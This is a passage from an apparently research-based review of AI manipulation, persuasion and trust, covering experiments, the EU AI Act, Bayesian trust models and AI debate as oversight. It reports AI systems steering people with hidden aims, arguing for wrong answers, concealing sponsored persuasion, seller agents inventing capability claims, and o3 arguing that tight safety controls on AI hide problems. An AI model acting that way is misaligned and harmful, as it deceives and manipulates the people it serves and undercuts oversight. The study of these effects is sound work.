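Most other definitions are based on how the influence works rather than on whether it leaves the receiver worse off. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. It cites the philosopher Robert Noggle, who calls the result a "faulty mental state". The study treats deception as the special case of deliberately causing false beliefs. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasises intent, and defines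 AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective hidden from them.

These definitions agree about a chatbot that lies to sell a worthless product for a secret sponsor. They come apart in less obvious cases, including several from earlier sections:

| Case | False statement | Gets round reasoning | Hidden aim | Receiver worse off on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prosecutor's best scheme, known to the judge | No | No | No | No |
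| The manager's inflated number, read by a trusting shareholder | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The assistant's selected explanations of a case file | No | Debatable | No | Yes |
| The speech about rising crime | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The manager's number is false nearly every time, but it still helps a shareholder who believes it. When the manager exaggerates by 0.16, that shareholder's squared error is about 0.026, compared with an average of 0.083 for a shareholder who ignores him and always invests 0.5.

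In the case-file example, a rule against lies or hidden aims would not have protected the judge. The assistant told her only true things, and everyone knew that the prosecution wanted a conviction, but the choice of what to explain still reduced her correct verdicts from 70 in 100 to 30.

The payoff test has awkward consequences too. It applies to a sender's policy, not to a single conversation. If the project's quality is exactly 0.5, the trusting shareholder would have done better to ignore the manager that time. The test also counts an honest but badly mistaken adviser as a manipulator, and it excludes a swindler whom nobody believes. Akbulut and colleagues would call the swindler's attempt a "process harm", which they consider present whether or not the attempt works. They distinguish it from "outcome harm", where someone changes his mind or behaviour to his own disadvantage.

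Intent and method matter for deciding whom to blame, but the receiver's payoff is more useful for deciding whether people need protection. This is especially true with language models, because one can measure a loss without knowing what the model intended. It can be hard to tell whether a model is lying or has lost track of the facts, as the fabricating prosecutors showed.

The payoff test is also a low standard, since the prosecutor's best scheme passes it without benefiting the judge. The test leaves out everyone except the receiver, including the innocent defendants she convicts.

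### A quiz with paid answers

To apply the test to real people, researchers need a decision with a known best answer, a payment that depends on what people choose, and a comparison group that hears nothing from the persuader. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) uses such tasks with a chatbot. In one, people divide a budget between two goods and earn a bonus if they come within 5 percent of the best division. Most experiments on AI persuasion lack at least one of these three elements.

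*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) had all three. In its first experiment, 888 of the 1,242 participants took a quiz with ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a human or an AI and might or might not be helpful.

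People working alone got 70.2 percent right. The others did as follows:

| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |

A persuader who always argued for the wrong answer would clearly be manipulating people by the payoff test. When Claude argued for wrong answers, it lowered its listeners' scores by 15 correct answers in 100, about twice as much as the human persuaders did. The last column shows the results for someone who hears arguments for right and wrong answers equally often. People who listened to human persuaders did exactly as well as those who worked alone, while those who listened to Claude did slightly worse, though the difference is small enough to be chance. On these figures, listening to Claude improves accuracy only if it argues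 for the right answer more than about 55 percent of the time.

The quiz takers did learn to follow Claude less often. After they had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed it on 60 percent of later questions, down from 73 percent. There was no such drop with human persuaders. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, people answered 75 percent of questions correctly when working alone and 58 percent when the model argued for the wrong answer.

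These results are the clearest evidence that a language model's persuasion can leave people worse off, and the harm came from arguments for false conclusions. The published comparison doesn't separate invented facts from true but misleading statements. Both models are old, so newer ones may do more harm, or help more when they argue for the truth.

### Harmful choices on paper

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary dilemmas about money or emotions. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones, such as an unnecessarily elaborate product or a way of coping that involved self-blame. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent, and rated them again. One agent tried to help, another had a hidden aim, and a third had both a hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

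In the financial dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in 61 percent of cases with the second agent and in 28 percent with the helpful one. (The paper's abstract gives 62 and 36 percent.) In the emotional dilemmas, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. The psychological tactics made no clear difference to these rates. Most participants still called the manipulative agents helpful, although some mentioned ulterior motives without being asked.

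The experiment supports the hidden-intent definition because giving the agent a secret aim was enough to change people's choices. The agents mostly used flattery, pleasant feelings and distraction, while invented information made up about 4 percent of the third agent's tactics in the financial dilemmas. Participants ended up with options that the researchers classified as worse. However, they lost nothing by choosing badly, and the comparison was with a helpful agent instead of no agent, so the figures overstate the loss relative to ignoring the AI.

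### A bookshop with secret sponsors

Steering people's choices of real goods proved easier than showing that the steering had left them worse off. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some readers used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot based on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

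| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one |
|---|---|
| Near the top of the search results | 22.4% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| The chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| The chatbot persuaded and hid that it was doing so | 40.7% |

Position in the list made little difference, so most of the effect came from the chatbot's words. Telling readers about the sponsorship hardly weakened this effect. The experiment doesn't show whether the words worked by giving information about the books or by describing them attractively.

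The researchers measured how much readers valued their chosen book by offering them a dollar in exchange for it. Between 30 and 39 percent of readers in each group kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points among readers whom the chatbot had tried to persuade, and by 1 point in the search group.

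The chatbot that concealed its persuasion was plainly manipulative by the hidden-intent definition, but the payoff test found that the readers it influenced were not measurably worse off. The measure is coarse because it registers a loss only if a book's value falls from above a dollar to below it. The design also removed a likely source of harm by choosing the sponsored books at random, which made them as good as the others on average. In a real shop, the seller of a poor product with a high profit margin has a strong reason to pay for promotion.

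### Moving opinions with information

Experiments on political opinions have had far more participants. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The average conversation lasted nine minutes, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

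Each model followed one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values or concentrate on facts and evidence. The instruction to use facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals did worse than the plain instruction. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion.

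Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate, but accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

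These experiments suggest that the models persuaded people by giving them information, and that falsehood was a by-product. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The false claims may have appeared because a model pushed to make many claims runs out of true ones.

A careful receiver would give little weight to the number of claims. If a model can produce 25 claims for either side of any issue, the 25 it produces for one side are not, by their number, evidence for that side. Each claim may still be informative, but only if the receiver can judge it.

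Personalisation added surprisingly little to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the participants' initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions their age, politics and other details. They also trained models on such data. These methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than one. The prosecutor gained ten convictions in 100 from knowing which judge he faced, because he had to tailor his scheme to an exact threshold. On political issues the same facts may work on most people, and any model receives the listener's objections during a conversation anyway. The question isn't settled, since Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and others in which messages tailored to personality were significantly more persuasive.

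### Out-arguing the experts

The volume of information also seems to explain why models now persuade better than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared frontier models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more.

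The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones. Whether they felt that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false, and false claims left them feeling just as well informed as true ones. People in this position can't rely on their own judgement to filter out false claims.

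When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Averages can also hide people who react in the opposite way. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that measuring short-term attitude changes isn't enough to explain how such persuasion works. In transcripts from a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories, they found people who dismissed the chatbot as naive or gullible, and they warn that such conversations may strengthen the beliefs of those who resist.

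These opinion experiments show that people changed their opinions, but they can't show that anyone ended up worse off, because agreeing with a policy has no payoff attached.

### Donations and petitions

The payoff test is no easier to apply to donations, even though they involve real money. In the last of the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21. The people who talked to Claude were therefore 21 pence worse off financially, on average, but someone who cares about children in need may be glad to have given. She is worse off by her own standards only if Claude misled her about what the money would achieve, and we can't tell whether it did from the size of her gift.

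The methods that change people's opinions may differ from those that change their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. However, the effects on opinions and on signing were uncorrelated, and giving facts about the issue had an advantage in changing opinions but not in getting people to sign.

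Larger stakes may also make people harder to persuade. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they chose to give. The sum was much larger than £1, but each participant had only a small chance of winning it. The advice may also have had no effect because a discussion with an adviser puts less pressure on people than a fundraising appeal does.

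### Persuading without a plan

Experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that an AI doesn't need to work out what its victim knows and exploit the gaps in order to manipulate them. OpenAI's o3 failed against a bot that reacted only to well-chosen facts, but did well against people who played the same role.

In a third experiment, with 79 people, the targets kept their own values, which the researchers estimated with a survey. When shown the survey answers, o3 succeeded in 94 percent of games and human persuaders in 54 percent, though o3's figure comes from only 18 games. When they had to find out the targets' values for themselves, o3 succeeded in 43 percent and humans in 37 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. In these games, o3 asked fewer questions than the human persuaders (an average of 0.6 against 1.3) and disclosed about twice as many facts.

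The facts o3 disclosed don't fully explain its success. Across the third experiment, o3 persuaded 66 percent of targets, but the same disclosures would have persuaded a bot with the values from the survey only 12 percent of the time. Moore and colleagues think persuaders changed how much people cared about different issues. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls on AI often hide problems.

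If a conversation changes what someone wants, the payoff test no longer gives a clear result. Her choice may be worse by her old values but better by her new ones, and the theory assumes that her payoffs stay fixed.

The test is easier to apply to the role-playing experiment, in which targets had assigned values. Targets who chose the persuader's favourite missed the best option, but so did targets who ignored the persuader and kept their first choice. People never chose worse than the bot would have with the same facts, and in 19 percent of games they chose better. The persuader changed people's choices and probably left some of them better off.

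### Do manipulative tactics work?

If a model doesn't need a plan, it may not need underhand tactics either. Akbulut and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two food supplements. The model had a hidden goal of persuading them towards one side. In one version it was told to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear or false urgency. In another it was given only the goal and told not to deceive. A comparison group read cards that also favoured one side.

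In the policy discussions, 30 percent of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use them, and 9 percent when it wasn't, but the model was often about as persuasive either way. Both versions beat the cards on most measures in finance and several in policy, while results in health were weaker and more mixed. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less persuasion, while casting doubt on the listener's surroundings and maligning other groups correlated with more. These correlations may not reflect the tactics' effects, because the listener's resistance may have provoked some of the tactics.

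The number of manipulative tactics a model uses is therefore a poor predictor of how much it sways people. How much it sways them is also a poor measure of harm, though Akbulut and colleagues use it as a proxy because deliberately harming participants would be unethical. Someone whom the model persuades to choose the safer fund may be better off. The funds and supplements were also fictitious, so nobody could gain or lose by choosing one over another.

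### Where the EU draws the line

The European Union's AI Act restricts manipulation based on both its method and its outcome. Article 5 covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit people's vulnerabilities. But as Akbulut and colleagues point out, it bans these practices only where they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

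The harm condition resembles the payoff test because neither likely harm nor an expected payoff depends on how one case turned out. But its threshold is much higher, since any average loss is enough under the payoff test. The bookshop chatbot that hid its persuasion would probably not fall under Article 5, because no reader lost more than the value of a cheap e-book. An assistant that cost each of ten million customers two euros a year would take 20 million euros a year from them, but this would not count as significant harm unless regulators added the losses together. Akbulut and colleagues measure smaller harms partly for this reason.

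The condition on techniques can also exclude cases. For example, the assistant who explained the case file harmed the judge using only true statements. An AI system that did the same would fall under the ban only if a court accepted that choosing which truths to explain is a manipulative or deceptive technique.

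## Trust: how much weight a receiver should give to words

Article 5 leaves most persuasion legal, so readers still have to decide for themselves how much to believe. In the odds form of Bayes' rule,

posterior odds = prior odds × weight of the message

Trust here means the weight the receiver gives a message, which is how many times likelier she thinks the sender is to send it if its claim is true than if it is false. At a weight of 1, she ignores the message. Warranted trust is the weight that the sender's actual behaviour justifies. Under his best scheme in the original courtroom example, the prosecutor says "convict" about every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. That warrants a weight of 7/3, which raises the judge's odds of guilt from 3:7 to even. If he said "convict" about every defendant, the word would warrant a weight of 1.

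### Too much trust and too little

A true message can deserve very little weight. Immorlica and colleagues give the example of a shopper considering a product that has each of two features with probability 1/2. If she buys it, she gains 2 if it has both features and loses 1 otherwise. An AI assistant knows about both features but can mention only one, and it never lies. Its designers reward it for seeming helpful, which they measure by how much the feature it mentions improves her expected payoff. Mentioning a missing feature brings no reward, because she wouldn't have bought the product anyway. Mentioning a feature the product has makes the purchase look worth 0.5 on average, so the assistant does that whenever it can.

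A shopper who understands this learns only that the product doesn't lack both features. Just one of the three remaining cases is good, so she can expect 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0 from buying, and the advice is worth nothing to her.

If a bad product costs her 1.2 instead of 1, believing the assistant does harm. The table compares it with an even-handed assistant that chooses at random which feature to discuss:

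| How the assistant chooses | Warranted weight of "it has this feature" | Chance that it has both | Average payoff from buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 1/2 | 0.40 |
| A feature the product has, if there is one | 1.5 | 1/3 | −0.13 |

A credulous shopper gives the selective assistant's words a weight of 3. She buys three products in four and loses an average of 0.1 for each product she asks about. A sceptic gives the even-handed assistant's words a weight of only 1.5, so she buys nothing and misses an average gain of 0.2. The sceptic's average loss is twice as large, but she never makes a bad purchase that would alert her to her mistake.

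A shopper who can't tell the two assistants apart should listen if the chance of meeting a selective one is below two thirds. Above that, she should ignore both, which means the even-handed assistant can no longer help her.

Distrust can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose an investigator wants the judge to reach the right verdict, but he counts the effort of each investigation as equal to a fifth of a right verdict. Without his reports, the judge acquits everyone and is right in 70 of 100 cases. If he investigates all 100 and she always follows his reports, she is right every time, so he gains 30 right verdicts for effort equal to 20. If she follows only half of his reports, he gains 15, which isn't worth the effort, so he stops investigating and his reports deserve no weight. She has to follow at least two thirds of them to keep him investigating.

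### Readers of text that AI may have written

People who aren't told whether AI wrote a message seem to judge the sender as if no AI had been used. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, showed 647 Americans an email from "Alex", such as a thank-you note or a job application. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and skill. The average standardised rating was 0.39 when they were told that Alex had written every word and −0.94 when they were told that a chatbot had. When they were told nothing about AI, it was 0.43, about the same as when they were told that Alex was the writer.

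A fourth group, told that either was possible, gave 0.13. If readers average their two impressions by probability, then

impression = (1 − p) × 0.39 + p × (−0.94)

and 0.13 implies that they put the probability p of a chatbot at about 19 percent. Zhu and Molnar consider this too low, because 46 percent of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But the average participant had done so on only 2.25 of the 14 days, or 16 percent, so 19 percent may be a fair guess for a single message. The group that heard nothing about AI is the clearer case of misplaced trust. Even there, the study doesn't show that people who use AI are less sincere or skilled, which a lower rating would need to be warranted. The data are also from November 2024, and readers may have become warier since.

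Telling readers that AI wrote a text usually lowers their trust. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosure consistently reduced trust in the people and organisations that used AI. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), trust fell even when participants already suspected AI, and the drop appears where readers think that only some texts come from AI.

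Readers can become less trusting without getting better at telling true from false. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news writing, describes an experiment in which the label "AI-generated" made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. Such a label makes readers reject more true headlines as well as more false ones.

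People may also say they trust a source less and still be just as influenced by it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people. A plain AI label did not change any of their ratings of a chatbot that flattered its users. Explicit warnings about flattery slightly reduced their trust ratings but not the chatbot's influence.

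A disclosure can reduce influence if people learn something new from it. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this kind of notice on 1,500 British adults, who talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label, a difference that could be due to chance. At least 98 percent of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so they learned little from the label.

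A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. The chatbot moved this group by only 6.3 points. The "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop experiment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because they didn't show readers what the chatbot had been told to do. Whether 6.3 points is closer to the warranted shift depends on how good the arguments were, and the experiment doesn't show whether people discounted false claims more than true ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a company can misreport its purpose, so they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

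### Agents that shop

When a language model chooses for a customer, researchers can measure its trust in a seller's words in money. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models two matched products, one with an extra sentence in its description. They raised the price of that product until the model chose it only half the time. The table shows the price premium that each sentence could offset for headphones:

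| Sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0 or less | 0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |

In the last row, the other product's description gave the same fact by saying that one buyer in ten returns it, so any premium is unwarranted. In the other rows, some trust may be reasonable if sellers rarely invent such claims. GPT-4o also gave less weight to irrelevant experts. A recommendation by "audio experts" was worth only 1.9 percent on a coffee machine, while one from suitable experts was worth 21.6 percent.

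These premiums reflect price sensitivity as well as trust, because a model that gives price little weight will accept a large premium for any sentence that sways it. Amazon's Nova Micro still chose some products at more than twice the price of the alternative. Each figure is also based on only six pairs of products, and most of the models are old.

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied newer models in a market where sellers could rewrite their own claims. The goods were real programs that collect data from Amazon or Instagram, ten for each site. The researchers had run every program beforehand, so they knew which of 360 questions each could answer. In each of 19 rounds, a seller agent could rewrite its program's description and was told only to get the program selected more often. The buyers, Claude Code and Codex, saw only the descriptions.

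On Amazon, buyers given the original descriptions picked a program that could answer the question 89 percent of the time. After sellers based on Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote the descriptions, this fell to about 30 percent, close to the 28 percent expected from choosing at random. On Instagram, it fell from 77 to 40 percent. These sellers claimed to provide data that their sample output didn't contain, and they copied the most popular descriptions until all the descriptions looked alike. Buyers then picked the first program in the list 61 to 79 percent of the time.

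Sellers based on the other four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also added claims, some of them false, but buyers' success barely fell. Cheap-talk theory predicts that descriptions will become worthless in all these markets, since every seller wants to be chosen whatever its program can do. In 16 of the 20 markets, the descriptions remained useful because most of the sellers' claims still matched their evidence. How much a buyer should trust a description therefore depended on which model had written it, and buyers couldn't see that. The Gemini sellers exaggerated only mildly when one added sentence told them to claim only what their program returned, but a real vendor decides whether to include it.

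### What a receiver is able to notice

Two readers of the same message may disagree because one sees clues that the other misses. Quanyan Zhu (2026), in *LLM Semantic Signaling Game and Mechanism Design*, builds this into a signalling game. The sender chooses an instruction for a language model, called a "semantic control", and the model writes a message that varies from run to run. The receiver scores the message using only the features she notices, so her score systematically omits the others. The features she notices depend on her awareness, which Zhu treats as her type.

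Zhu approximates the scores by bell curves, which makes the weight of a message easy to calculate. Suppose the receiver wants to spot phishing, meaning emails that try to trick people into giving away passwords or money. Genuine emails have an average score of 0 and phishing emails an average of d, both with a standard deviation of 1. An email with score x then changes her log odds that it is phishing by

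d·x − d²/2

For a reader who notices many clues, d might be 2. A typical phishing email then multiplies her odds that it is phishing by 7.4, and if she rejects everything above the midpoint, she catches 84 percent of phishing and rejects 16 percent of genuine mail. With d = 1, the email multiplies those odds by only 1.6, and she catches 69 percent of phishing but rejects 31 percent of genuine mail. If the sender's wording has only suspicious features that she can't see, d is 0 for her, and reasoning carefully about the score won't help.

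The model explains why general warnings don't help much. Telling Zhu and Molnar's participants that a chatbot might have written the email made them more suspicious of Alex, but gave them no new way to tell whether one had. In Zhu's terms, a warning alone changes only a reader's prior odds, while training her to notice more features raises d.

Zhu considers three remedies: changing what receivers notice, making deceptive instructions less rewarding to use, and changing the mix of receivers. He aims for an equilibrium in which all senders do best by using harmless wording. In his simulations, the first two remedies reduced successful phishing. The simulations don't show how easily real readers learn to notice more, or how soon attackers find features that readers still miss.

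### Checks, reputations and a model of one's own

Disclosure games assume that senders can't forge evidence, and checking claims restores that assumption. Tang and colleagues suggest that a marketplace, which can observe its tools running, should show what each tool returned next to its description. This would have helped their buyers a great deal. Checking doesn't work for claims that no record covers, such as forecasts, or when checks are so rare that forging still benefits the sender. It also wouldn't stop the assistant that mentions only the features a product has, since all its statements are true.

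Reputation can partly replace the missing commitment, because a seller who lies loses future customers, but only if buyers act on it. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), 12 model sellers offered used cars to 12 model buyers, and one fraudster secretly controlled some of the sellers. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings while the fraudster's fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, yet buyers did not systematically act on the difference. When the fraudster controlled nine sellers, those sellers took 10 to 17 percent of all revenue. With six fraudulent sellers, adding software to guide the buyer models cut the fraudster's share by about 30 percent. Reputation protects buyers even less if a seller can reopen under a new name. It also does nothing for an honest newcomer, as applicants on Freelancer.com found when employers turned from letters to track records.

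A model that reads on the receiver's behalf could make it reasonable again to assume that she updates correctly. It can compare hundreds of offers and look for facts that sellers left out. But GPT-4o accepted a premium of about 22 percent for a rewording of the same fact, so a receiver who chooses her agent carelessly could end up worse off than if she had read the offers herself. She can reduce this risk by first testing the agent on matched products, as Buecheler and colleagues did, but results for one model don't carry over to another.

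The agent must also serve the customer's interests. Salvi and colleagues point out that in a conversational shop, the same model answers the customer's questions and chooses which products to highlight. If she pays for her own agent, the seller no longer influences that choice, but the agent may still favour whatever seems helpful, like the assistant in the example by Immorlica and colleagues.

### Competing senders

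A receiver who can't check a sender herself may be able to rely on his opponent. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts made the classic argument in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). Suppose the prosecution and the defence both know the whole case file, and either can show the judge any part of it but can't forge anything. If she is about to give a different verdict from the one she would give after seeing the whole file, one side prefers the fully informed verdict and can get it by showing her the rest. She reaches that verdict even if she is naive and reads nothing into silence. With only one sender, she would have to be suspicious of what he left out to reach it.

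This fails if everyone who holds the evidence benefits from the same mistake, as two makers of the same unsafe product might. It also fails if only one side has seen the evidence. It applies to facts but not to interpretations, because in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model rival explanations can cancel out good evidence.

A different argument applies to senders who commit to investigations, like the original prosecutor. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, find that competition between such senders can increase or reduce what the receiver learns. If each sender can bring about any more informative outcome on his own, whatever the others do, the receiver never learns less than she would if the senders colluded. Otherwise, for some preferences, she can learn less.

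In the courtroom, the condition holds if either side can order any test it likes. The prosecutor's best scheme leaves the judge thinking guilt and innocence are equally likely after a "convict" result. A defence lawyer who wants an acquittal will then order a test that reveals whether the defendant is guilty, which frees half of those defendants. If the judge is inclined to acquit someone who might be guilty, the prosecutor gains from another test. At least one side therefore wants another test until the judge is certain, so her verdict is always right. Adding a second prosecutor instead of a defence lawyer would change nothing, because both prosecutors would be happy with the original scheme.

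The condition fails when pieces of information are useful only together. Suppose one firm sells phones and another sells chargers, each with one of two plug types, and a customer buys both only if she is confident that they fit. If neither firm states its plug type, neither gains by stating it alone, because knowing one plug type doesn't help her judge the fit. Both can therefore stay silent in equilibrium, although they would sell more if both spoke.

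If disclosure costs money, the receiver can end up knowing less with two senders than with one. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that this can happen because each sender may disclose less when he expects the other to inform her. In *Competition in Persuasion*, a laboratory experiment with the same title as the theory paper, Wu and Ye found that two rivals taking turns revealed more information in total than a single sender.

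Some researchers hope that competition between AI companies will protect users in this way. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) finds that companies competing for each user have to reveal everything to win her, even if none of them shares her goals. But the result builds on Bayesian persuasion, so it assumes a commitment that users can't normally check. The sellers studied by Tang and colleagues also competed fiercely, but they could neither commit nor offer verifiable evidence, and under one model the competition made their descriptions useless.

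### Debates in front of a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AI systems should argue for opposite answers, with a person or a weaker model judging which is right. Debate is usually compared with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in several experiments did worse with a consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time than they did with debaters, and that many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can point to that evidence. In line with Milgrom and Roberts's argument, debate has helped most reliably when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not.

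*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without such a hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges chose the correct statement 41.3 percent of the time before the debate and 57.6 percent after it. With a single consultant, their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

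The improvement is encouraging, but the percentages are consistent with only 53 of 92 judges finally choosing the right statement out of two, which is not clearly better than tossing a coin. The debate group also started lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Groups of people whose votes were weighted differently did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

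Model judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though the drop could be due to chance. Larger panels of models were no more accurate after discussion or voting. In panels of similar judges, minorities with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than minorities with the wrong answer did.

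The results may be mixed partly because some judges take a critic's word without checking it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming or logic problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Compared with consultancy, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions.

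In the three successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge treated its criticisms as claims to verify. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge checked the solution far less often after receiving criticism, which it summarised as if it were testimony. Because the critic's advantage and the judge's verification occurred together, five combinations are too few to separate their effects.

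Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single independent criticism gave most of the benefit with less work. These problems suit debate well because a judge can step through a program or test a rule on an example. On many forecasts and policy questions, a judge can't check what either side says, so she must again decide how much weight to give each debater's word.
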